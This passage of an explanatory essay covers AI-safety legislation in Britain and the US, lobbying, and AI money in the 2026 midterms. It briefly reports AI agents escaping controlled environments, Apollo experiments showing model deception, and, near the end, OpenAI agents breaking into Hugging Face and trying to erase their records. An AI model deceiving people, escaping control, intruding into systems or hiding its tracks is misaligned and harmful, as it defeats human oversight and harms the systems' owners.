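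Individuals who broke the main prohibitions could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally order the offending models destroyed. Good intentions would be no defence. A London company could therefore commit an offence by deliberately making its model much better at hacking autonomously, even if it wanted to find weaknesses before criminals did and the model was nowhere near superintelligent. Miotti says that prohibition is "not about AI in general", which fairly describes the aim, but this bill would restrict some work on existing AI.

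The offences would cover only projects that do a substantial part of their work in Britain, although people abroad who directed that work could also be guilty. A company working entirely abroad could continue, so the draft requires the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban and to hold a ministerial meeting about it every six months. Parliament would also have to correct a clause that sets the penalty for an offence under section 13(7). That section requires the Home Secretary to review the assessment behind the required precautions, and it creates no offence.

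Parliament will probably never do that work, because private members' bills, which come from backbenchers and peers rather than ministers, seldom become law. Ministers control most of the Commons timetable and normally leave 13 Fridays a session for backbenchers' bills. MPs who win a ballot get the best of that time. Sobel appears to have used the ten-minute rule, which gives an MP a short speech but no guarantee of a later debate. If the Commons reaches such a bill at the end of a Friday, one MP can stop it by shouting "object".

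Bills that start in the Lords do no better without ministers' help. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists no activity on that bill after its formal introduction in March 2025. Backbenchers have sometimes changed the law in important ways, as with the Abortion Act of 1967, but ministers gave that bill extra time.

On the day Sobel introduced his bill, Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government would not support a ban but was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks. Backbenchers often propose such bills to draw attention to a subject, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Sobel wrote that his bill would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep". It has had some success by that standard, since ministers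 had to state a position and more than 70 parliamentarians publicly asked the prime minister to change it.

### Four American measures

American legislators have received requests of very different sizes.

| Measure | Leading sponsors | Training threshold, in operations | Penalties | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Scott Wiener (Democrat) | 10²⁶ | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
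| New York's RAISE Act | Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes (Democrats) | 10²⁶ | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | 10²⁶ | At least $1 million a day | In a Senate committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar and Yassamin Ansari (Democrats) | 10²⁵ for the pause | Up to 20 years in prison; forced dissolution of companies | In committee in both houses |

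**Transparency laws.** California's governor signed SB 53 in 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model. They must tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and they may not punish employees who report catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows 72 hours for incident reports and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

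Neither law requires a company to get permission before it releases a model. A developer writes its own safety plan, and the state can fine it for breaking the plan or lying about it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes a draft federal law that defines the same terms, "frontier developer" and "critical safety incident", and would add independent organisations to verify what companies do.

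**Compulsory testing.** Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a programme for testing advanced AI. Developers would have to take part and hand over information about a model's design and training. Nobody could release a model commercially without complying, according to Congress.wiki. CongressDocket reports that the bill addresses incidents including loss of control and scheming, and that it legally defines superintelligence. The bill asks for more than SB 53 because it would make commercial release depend on compliance with a federal programme, but it would not ban any line of research.

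**A ban.** On 3 September 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar followed in the House the next day. Sanders's office presented it as a way to hold companies to their own promises, such as OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" if it could not make its systems safe.

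The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence, which its supporters have described in more than one way. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary by Sanders and Casar, includes systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release, published in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead refers to systems that exceed human abilities across most domains. Both also include systems capable of disempowering humanity.

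The choice between "match" and "exceed" could decide whether the ban applies to a product already on sale. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and Brockman said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as a person.

The bill would also halt work on systems with certain "precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify their own functions. Apollo's experiments suggest that some models can already deceive people, so regulators would have to decide how capable of deception a model must be before the ban applies.

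A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a board of scientific advisers, would enforce all this. It would watch for dangerous abilities, supervise their removal and approve advanced systems before release. Development of advanced AI would pause until the department was fully staffed and had written its rules. The Standard reports that during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or release one that was not already in use. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by not staffing it. A company might be unable to retrain a model already on the market to fix a fault, unless the final law made an exception.

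People who recklessly broke some of the rules could face prison or a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

### What 10²⁵ operations would cover

The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, each a single step of arithmetic. Researchers usually estimate the total for a language model as

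*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) that process each piece of text, and *D* is the number of pieces of text in training. OpenAI has never published the figures for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Unconfirmed reports put *N* at about 280 billion and *D* at about 13 trillion, which gives

*C* ≈ 6 × (2.8 × 10¹¹) × (1.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵.

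If that estimate is about right, GPT-4 is roughly twice the Sanders-Casar threshold but only about a fifth of the threshold in the other three measures.

Casar said, correctly, that the bill would not pause all AI. Small and specialised systems would usually fall below the threshold. But the pause would affect any company that wanted to train a general model on the scale of a 2023 model, not only the few companies closest to superintelligence. The secretary of the new department would adjust the threshold every year and could raise it, though the first secretary would take office only after the pause had begun. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger, because developers learn to get the same abilities with less. This is a reason to set the threshold low, though a low threshold covers more models that are probably harmless.

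### How much to ask for

Supporters of a modest request argue that more legislators will vote for it. When Sanders and Casar published their bill, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that they "deserve credit" for taking superintelligence seriously, but that "a more measured approach" was needed. Modest laws can also build the institutions that stricter ones would need. An office that had spent three years reading incident reports would know much more about AI than a new department writing rules while the industry waited.

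Miotti thinks a modest request is inadequate because slowing the development of superintelligence doesn't prevent it. A legislator who asks only for incident reports may also lead colleagues to think that reports are enough. And a demand for a ban might help moderates, because compulsory testing looks like a compromise compared with a proposal for 20 years in prison. Social scientists call this a *radical flank effect*. It can also hurt moderates, if opponents use the most extreme proposal to discredit everyone who shares the concern.

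So far, only modest requests have become law. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act passed in states where Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office, while the bill to ban superintelligence went to a Republican-controlled Congress. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) noted that even less sweeping AI rules had struggled there. The two Senate bills are a fairer comparison because they went to the same committee. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has sponsors from both parties and was introduced a year earlier, but Legisletter's *S. 2938* shows no action after the day it was introduced. Moderation and bipartisan support were not enough to advance the bill in that Congress.

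The charge that modest laws hide the danger is weaker. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill mentions loss of control, scheming and superintelligence, and SB 53 counts a model that evades its developer's control among the catastrophic risks. Sobel put a definition of superintelligence into an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. A legislator can name the danger in full and still ask for a small remedy. Miotti's objection that the remedy would be too small still applies, because a company could report to California that a model had evaded its control and continue to develop it.

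Events in Britain fit the idea that large requests make moderate ones more likely to succeed, but they don't prove it. In the January debate, peers who rejected a moratorium proposed reporting duties and compulsory testing instead. In September, ministers refused a ban but said they were considering narrower measures. However, Harding had suggested the ethics commission before Hunt's debate began, and the summer's security breaches may have led ministers to consider narrower measures even without Sobel.

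The American evidence is no clearer. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up pending bills on AI oversight because, the members said, AI agents had escaped from controlled environments. They asked before Sanders introduced his bill, but possibly after he announced it.

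Sanders had made a large request before. On 25 March 2026 he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Six months later, Congress had not passed even a moderate law of that kind.

Both Senate bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so Sanders and Hawley would have to reintroduce them. Ansari wants a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the Democrats' agenda "on day 1". According to Stanton, who wrote after the November elections, Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress, but Trump could veto whatever they pass. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, so many Republicans would have to vote against their own president. A testing bill written by a Republican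 senator has a better chance of persuading them than a ban written by Sanders.

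## What lobbying and election money buys

Groups that want to influence AI law spend money on lobbyists who meet politicians, experts who do work that legislators' offices have no time for, and election advertising. Of these, only advertising can change who holds office.

### Why lobbyists visit their friends

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be odd if their job were to win over or buy off politicians, as people often assume. The political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff offered an explanation in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006). Legislators care about more subjects than their offices have time to work on. When a lobbyist gives an ally research, draft text and news of what other members intend, the ally can get more done on the lobbyist's subject.

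Suppose an office has *H* hours of work available each week, and one unit of progress takes *a* hours on AI or *b* hours on anything else. If *A* and *B* are the amounts of progress, the office faces the limit

*aA* + *bB* = *H*.

A lobbyist who supplies *S* hours of help on AI moves the limit to

*aA* + *bB* = *H* + *S*,

where *bB* still cannot exceed *H*, because the lobbyist will not work on other subjects. The legislator's priorities have not changed, but the office can now afford more of what the legislator wanted anyway.

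For example, if a legislator's office spends five hours a week on AI and a campaign group supplies another 10, the office can do three times as much on AI. Or it can move two of its own hours to housing and still have 13 for AI. A legislator who doesn't care about AI has no use for the extra hours, and one who opposes the group's goals would refuse them. Hall and Deardorff therefore expect lobbying to change how hard legislators work on a subject more than how they vote.

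Alex Sobel's bill fits this model well. He already supported ControlAI when it gave him a full draft, and an MP with a handful of staff could hardly have written the bill's register of computing suppliers and new criminal offences alone. ControlAI's early work fits less well, because García Martínez wrote to politicians who had shown no interest in AI. The model takes legislators' priorities as given, so it is better at explaining how advocates help existing allies than how they find new ones.

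Help of this kind can influence a law without changing anyone's mind. A legislator who only wants "to do something on AI", like those whose aides visit Samuel Hammond, may accept the first draft offered, and the group that wrote it will have chosen the definitions, thresholds and penalties.

### Do richer lobbies win?

The best-known study of the question is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues. They randomly sampled 98 issues on which groups were lobbying in Washington, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed each issue for about four years. On roughly 60% of the issues, policy did not change. A side's resources were only weakly related to whether it got what it wanted.

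One reason is that rich and poor groups often work together, so the sides are less unequal than their individual members. Another is that existing policy is hard to change, even for people with money. But this second reason also limits the finding, because existing law already reflects the victories of groups that were powerful in the past, and a company that likes the current law gets what it wants whenever the law stays the same. The study also provides little evidence about issues that nobody managed to put before Congress.

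The dispute over AI is a test case because a rich coalition wants change. Leading the Future and its allies want Congress to override state AI laws. As of July 2026, Republicans had tried and failed to do this several times, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). The coalition's money had not overcome the obstacles that Baumgartner and his colleagues describe.

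Those obstacles help the coalition when it wants to stop a federal law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block one, and the industry could keep the law as it is even if it lost most of the arguments. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told the syndicated news service carried by NDTV Profit that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats after the November 2026 elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so they will need at least four Republican votes.

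### Meetings with ministers

British ministers publish lists of their meetings with outside organisations. Using these lists, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025. The science department, which leads on AI, held 314 of them, or about five a week. In its AI meetings, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to one. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while everyone from outside the industry had 28 combined.

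These figures aren't quite consistent, since 314 divided by 28 is about 11. One may be a count of meetings and the other a count of the organisations attending them. The imbalance is large either way. The authors have ties to ControlAI and wanted to show the opposition it faced, but anyone can check their count against the government's own lists.

The comparison with ControlAI, which had about one such meeting, is less fair because ControlAI mostly meets backbenchers and peers, and nobody has to publish those meetings. It has also briefed the prime minister's office. The companies may have met many backbenchers too, and the published lists omit informal conversations and meetings with special advisers.

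Still, ministers decide which British bills get parliamentary time, so the companies' meetings with them are the more useful ones. It is harder to tell what the companies gain, because a minister may meet Google to discuss a data centre, or to complain. The government's refusal to back a ban on superintelligence suited the industry, but a government that wanted investment and growth might have refused without any meetings.

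American companies must report what they spend on federal lobbying. OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024, almost seven times its 2023 total, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Both have expanded their lobbying since. Meta reported more than $24 million for 2024, though it lobbies on many subjects besides AI. Groups such as Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund lobby Congress with far smaller budgets than Meta's.

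Money can also buy access indirectly. In one field experiment, congressional offices gave people who identified themselves as donors meetings with more senior staff. But a small group with an unusual message can get meetings too, as ControlAI did in Washington. Permanent lobbyists give a company a larger advantage, because they can come back every week and notice when somebody changes a definition deep in a long bill.

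### Experts on loan

An outside organisation can also pay an expert to work in a legislator's office. In October 2023, Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, was paying the salaries of AI specialists it placed in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon's main funder was Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a foundation financed chiefly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Preventing an AI catastrophe had long been one of the foundation's priorities.

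Critics told Politico that this amounted to undue influence. They thought the network drew Congress's attention to speculative disasters and away from the harms AI was already causing. They also suspected that the rules its members favoured, such as licences for the most advanced models, would protect leading companies from competition. Moskovitz had invested in one of those companies, Anthropic.

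Horizon replied that it did not tell its fellows what to think or which policies to support. Its defenders could also point out that the American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to work in Congress since 1973, and that Congress needed them even more after it abolished its own technology office. Two months after its first report, Politico found that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other companies were helping to pay for a group of the association's AI fellows in Congress. Both sides of the dispute over regulation therefore had ties to experts placed in government.

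In Hall and Deardorff's terms, a fellow is an unusually large subsidy of perhaps 40 hours of work a week. Unlike a lobbyist, a fellow takes direction from the office, so a senator uninterested in superintelligence can ask the fellow to write about medical devices. This is a good answer to the charge that a foundation controls the office, but a weaker one to the charge that it influences the office. An office borrows an expert because nobody there knows the subject, so its staff can't easily notice which papers the expert left out of a memo.

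The danger of selective advice is greatest if most of the available experts come from one intellectual circle. If congressional offices turned those experts away, they would have to rely on company lobbyists, who also choose what to leave out. Congress could depend less on both groups by paying for its own specialists. Short of that, an office could ask someone with a different funder to read an expert's memo.

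### How the election networks are built

Election money became important in this dispute in August 2025, when Leading the Future launched with around $100 million. By April 2026 it claimed to have raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave a similar amount. OpenAI itself is not the donor, although headlines often describe the network as the company's.

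Public First was set up to counter it. Public First Action, a nonprofit that need not disclose its donors, is at the centre of a network that also includes three super PACs. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* describes how money moves between them.

| Network | Super PACs | Known donors | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Leading the Future; Think Big (for Democrats); American Mission (for Republicans) | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans, Joe Lonsdale, Ron Conway, Perplexity | One national framework that overrides state laws |
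| Public First | Public First PAC; Jobs and Democracy PAC (for Democrats); Defending Our Values PAC (for Republicans) | Anthropic (to the nonprofit only), Dario Amodei, employees of AI companies | Stricter rules; states keep their laws unless Congress passes a comprehensive one |
| Guardrails Alliance | Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers | Strong safety rules and workers' rights |

The two large networks disagree less than their competing ads suggest. Both support some safeguards, especially for children. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be natural if Washington passed a comprehensive law. Leading the Future supports the version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed.

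Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving Public First Action $20 million. The company did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while its opponents spent heavily on politics (WYSU, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred spending the gift on elections. A spokesman told CNBC that the money was for educating the public about AI policy. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later reported that Anthropic had provided half of the $80 million Public First Action had raised, which implies that the company had given about $40 million by then.

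The restriction is weaker than it seems because a restricted donation can free up other money for elections. If a nonprofit plans to spend $20 million from other donors on public education and a company pays for that education instead, the nonprofit can spend the $20 million on elections without breaking any promise. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action transferred nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was campaigning for Alex Bores. Anthropic can truthfully say that its money did not pay for that campaign, but its money may have made the transfer easier. Its employees and executives also gave to the Public First super PAC as individuals, including $1 million from Amodei.

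Leading the Future's spending is hard to follow for a different reason. It paid more than $30 million to newly created Delaware companies, according to The Intercept's analysis as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained in May that this hid the names of the consultants and advertisers who did the work. Leading the Future says its methods are legal. The Federal Election Commission would have to decide, but in October it had too few members to act on complaints.

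### The race against Alex Bores

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, was one of the two lead sponsors of the RAISE Act. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where the Democratic nominee was almost certain to win the seat. Leading the Future made him its first major target.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to reduce the bill's penalties and weaken its reporting duties before she signed it. According to CNBC, Leading the Future accepted the weakened law but opposed Bores because he had pushed for the stronger version. Think Big spent about $8 million against him.

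Public First responded by spending about $15 million to support Bores. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gives a total of $19 million because she counts all the super PACs that supported AI safety. Sledge found that the two main networks together spent $21.3 million, which would leave about $13 million for Public First. By each of these estimates, Bores's supporters in the AI dispute outspent his opponents.

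Bores lost anyway. Micah Lasher, another member of the assembly, won on 23 June with 39% of the vote. Bores came second, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was a distant third. Observers had expected Lasher to win, and he had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York. The result therefore doesn't show that Bores, who had tried to regulate AI, lost because of the $8 million spent against him. Nobody can tell how he would have done if both AI networks had stayed away.

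Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he pledged to pursue much the same rules as Bores. "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," he told the AI companies in his victory speech. Public First therefore lost little on policy when Bores was defeated, since Leading the Future had kept him out of Congress but got another advocate of regulation.

The race also hurt Leading the Future. It mobilised people who cared about AI safety, and Brockman's employees objected so strongly that he cancelled a second donation of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit. In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

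### The November results

NDTV Profit counted wins for 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future and 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

Reported totals for the groups' spending vary widely, mainly because they count different things. Some include spending by cryptocurrency companies, which ran a similar and much larger campaign. Molly White, who writes about the technology industry, combines AI and cryptocurrency spending in most of her figures, including those in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White 2026).

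| Amount | Who spent it | On what | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future | The midterms as a whole | NDTV Profit |
| More than $63 million | Public First, by its own figures | The midterms as a whole | NDTV Profit |
| $50.7 million | Both networks | Primaries | Sledge |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs | 68 House and Senate seats | Stan, from White's tracker |
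| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency companies | The midterms as a whole | White |

The first two rows add up to $117 million, far more than the $79 million in White's tracker. According to a TechCrunch report summarised in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries. It spent about $10 million more on the general election, bringing its spending on congressional candidates to roughly $37 million. The rest of its $54 million includes more than $2 million for a candidate for governor of Florida, and presumably running costs.

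Subtracting Leading the Future's primary spending from the two networks' $50.7 million leaves about $23 million for Public First, which had added only $1.1 million in the general election by 26 October. Much of the $63 million it claims must therefore have gone to something else, perhaps the nonprofit's educational advertising, or been spent after that date. Smaller groups also account for some of the $79 million. Guardrails Alliance, for example, spent $612,000 against a North Carolina Republican whom Leading the Future had backed in her primary.

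On any of these figures, AI money was a modest part of the election. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million.

Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, than on any other general-election candidate. It and a closely linked super PAC spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million on her, depending on the report. Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", defeated her in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. White found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning.

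These defeats do not show that AI money repels voters. Most of the money on the losing side came from cryptocurrency companies, which spent $64 million on one Senate race in Ohio. Republicans were also losing across the country. The president's party usually does badly in midterm elections, and in 2026 voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran (The Straits Times, *US midterms*). The main Republican fund for Senate races spent more than $558 million and lost its five biggest contests. Groups that favour the AI industry had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*), so a bad year for Republicans was bound to hurt those groups.

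### Why win rates mislead

A record of 41 wins out of 48 depends mostly on which candidates a group chooses. For example, one hypothetical group might back 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have an even chance, while another backs 17 underdogs with a 40% chance each.

| | Group that backs favourites | Group that backs underdogs |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 48 | 17 |
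| Wins expected without its money | 40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.5 = 42 | 17 × 0.4 = 6.8 |
| Actual wins | 42 | 10 |
| Win rate | 88% | 59% |
| Wins above expectation | 0 | About 3 |

The group with the much better win rate has changed nothing. A fairer measure of a group's effect is

*W* − (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ),

where *W* is the number of its candidates who won and each *p* is one candidate's chance of winning without its help. Even this measure needs caution when the numbers are small. Seventeen such underdogs would win 10 or more races about one time in 11 with no help from anybody.

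Nobody has published the *p* values for the real groups, but Leading the Future clearly preferred likely winners. Two of the Senate candidates it promised money, Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, were already the front-runners, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. By July, 25 of its 28 candidates had won their primaries and only one had lost. After the summer, it spent mostly on safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

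Public First's lower rate does not show that it changed more results. It also backed sitting members, such as Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah. The race it most plausibly changed may be the North Carolina primary of Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. A Public First super PAC spent more than $1.6 million supporting her, and she won narrowly enough that the money could have made the difference, though so could many other things.

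The success rate also depends on whether one counts seats or dollars. White, in *Election results*, examined spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs in the primaries for 88 seats. The spending achieved its purpose in 80 of them, or 91%, but only 72% of the dollars were spent on the winning side, because some of the most expensive efforts failed.

Backing a candidate who is sure to win can still make sense. It earns goodwill with someone who will vote on AI laws for years, and it often costs less than backing a candidate in a close race. A group that mainly wants to stop laws needs 41 friendly senators to sustain a filibuster, and their margins of victory don't matter. The high win rate also makes the group look more powerful to the rest of Congress.

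### Does the threat work even when the spending fails?

Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a message to other politicians. Leading the Future was warning that anybody who pushes for AI rules without the industry's agreement may become a target, while Public First was signaling that supporters of AI rules can expect help.

This kind of threat can be very cheap. If an $8 million campaign against one legislator persuades 20 others not to sponsor a bill, the group has spent $400,000 per legislator deterred, whether or not the target would have lost anyway. If the hint of a campaign is enough to deter all 20, the group need not spend anything on them.

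Its model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent heavily in the 2024 elections. Congress then passed a major law that the industry wanted. Many people concluded that the spending had frightened legislators into it, though voters had also just elected a president who favoured cryptocurrency. Fairshake helped defeat Sherrod Brown in Ohio in 2024, but he won there in 2026 despite the $64 million spent against him. White thinks legislators now have much less reason to be afraid.

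The evidence on AI points the same way. Three prominent sponsors of state AI laws ran for Congress in 2026. Bores lost, but Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado won with Public First's help. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, defied both the White House and AI super PACs over his transparency bill. He won his race for the state senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Sanders and Casar introduced their ban three months after Bores's defeat. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI safety caucus, and Politico reported that Representative Lori Trahan was making her bill on advanced AI stricter, as Lau and colleagues note.

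But these are the people who were not deterred. A legislator who considered sponsoring a bill, remembered Bores and worked on another issue instead would not appear in any list. To measure deterrence, researchers would have to compare the number of bills introduced by legislators who faced a credible threat with the number introduced by similar legislators who did not. Nobody appears to have done this for AI.

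Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit's news service that legislators would be "much more frightened" of angering voters than of the industry's spending. He is probably right as long as voters want more regulation and are paying attention. But fear of voters offers less protection for the details of a bill, such as the reporting duties that New York weakened, because very few voters will read about them.

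### Advertisements about something else

Most voters who saw these groups' advertisements would not have learned that AI companies or investors had paid for them. News Times (2026) described both networks' advertisements as generic, and super PAC names like American Mission and Jobs and Democracy PAC don't mention AI. Before the Texas primaries, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune found no explicit reference to AI in it, only a line about technology investment to "defeat China".

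An advertisement has to win votes, and most people choose a candidate for reasons other than AI. In a survey by Blue Rose Research that Rogelberg cites, AI had risen faster in importance than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. The AI industry is also unpopular. In a poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate whom an AI super PAC had helped. Guardrails Alliance commissioned that poll and had an interest in the result, but Leading the Future's advertising suggests that it had reached a similar conclusion.

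When a group did mention AI, doing so did not obviously help. In Kansas, the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future ran an ad that promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it for their own benefit. The Republican senator the group supported, Roger Marshall, lost his seat.

The message about AI is therefore meant for the candidate, who knows who paid, and the money is a poor guide to what voters want. People who chose Gober because he supported Trump did not endorse a national law that overrides state rules, and a legislator who treats such victories as a mandate for light regulation has misread them. The same is true of Public First's victories in races where its advertisements were not about AI.

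It also leaves the candidate free to oppose the donor on AI, because the candidate has promised voters nothing about it and the donor can't easily complain in public. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida. He then supported state AI regulations that the group's donors oppose.

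## How public opinion, incidents and insider warnings raise attention

Voters can give legislators a reason to defy donors, but neither voters nor legislators pay attention to one subject for long. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon studied why governments take up some subjects and ignore others. He conducted 247 interviews over four years with people who worked on health and transport policy in and around the federal government.

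Kingdon concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop more or less independently. People come to see a condition as a problem, often after a disaster or a worrying change in a statistic. Specialists work out proposals, most of which fail because they are impractical, cost too much or offend the people who would have to approve them. Politics changes through elections, shifts in the national mood and pressure from organised groups. A subject is most likely to become law when somebody brings all three together during a short opening, which he called a *policy window*.

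Advocates often have a proposal first and wait for a problem to attach it to. Supporters of urban public transport, for example, promoted it as a solution to congestion, then to pollution, then to the energy shortage. Kingdon also found that a dramatic event is rarely enough by itself and mostly strengthens a concern people already had. The window for action closes when people feel they have dealt with the problem, when nobody has a workable proposal, or when something else takes their attention.

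The theory is easier to apply in hindsight, because if a bill fails, one can always say that the window was never really open. It works better as a checklist than as a way to predict laws. Congress's two surges of interest in AI, in 2023 and 2026, fell short on different items.

### The surge of 2023

On 16 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that if AI went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He proposed a federal agency to license the most powerful models, with safety standards and outside audits. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted an earlier statement in which Altman had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," Blumenthal suggested, and Altman answered the point about jobs. Ten weeks later the same subcommittee heard from Amodei, Bengio and Russell.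 By 2025 Blumenthal was sponsoring an AI testing bill that mentions loss of control.

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023. More than 60 senators came to the first, where they could listen to Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, and union and civil-rights leaders. Schumer asked the guests whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and they all raised their hands. The question was so broad that their agreement settled little. Josh Hawley stayed away and called the event a "giant cocktail party" for the industry.

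In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues, two of them Republicans, published a roadmap that recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence and left committees to write the laws. Congress passed no law on catastrophic risk. President Biden had ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, but Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. The main federal law on AI harms from these years was the Take It Down Act of 2025, whose supporters could introduce legislators to victims. It made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made fakes.

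### The surge of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to erase the records of what they had done, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). Earlier evidence of misbehaving AI had come mostly from staged tests, but this attack had a real victim. Geoffrey Hinton called the incident a "little Chernobyl".

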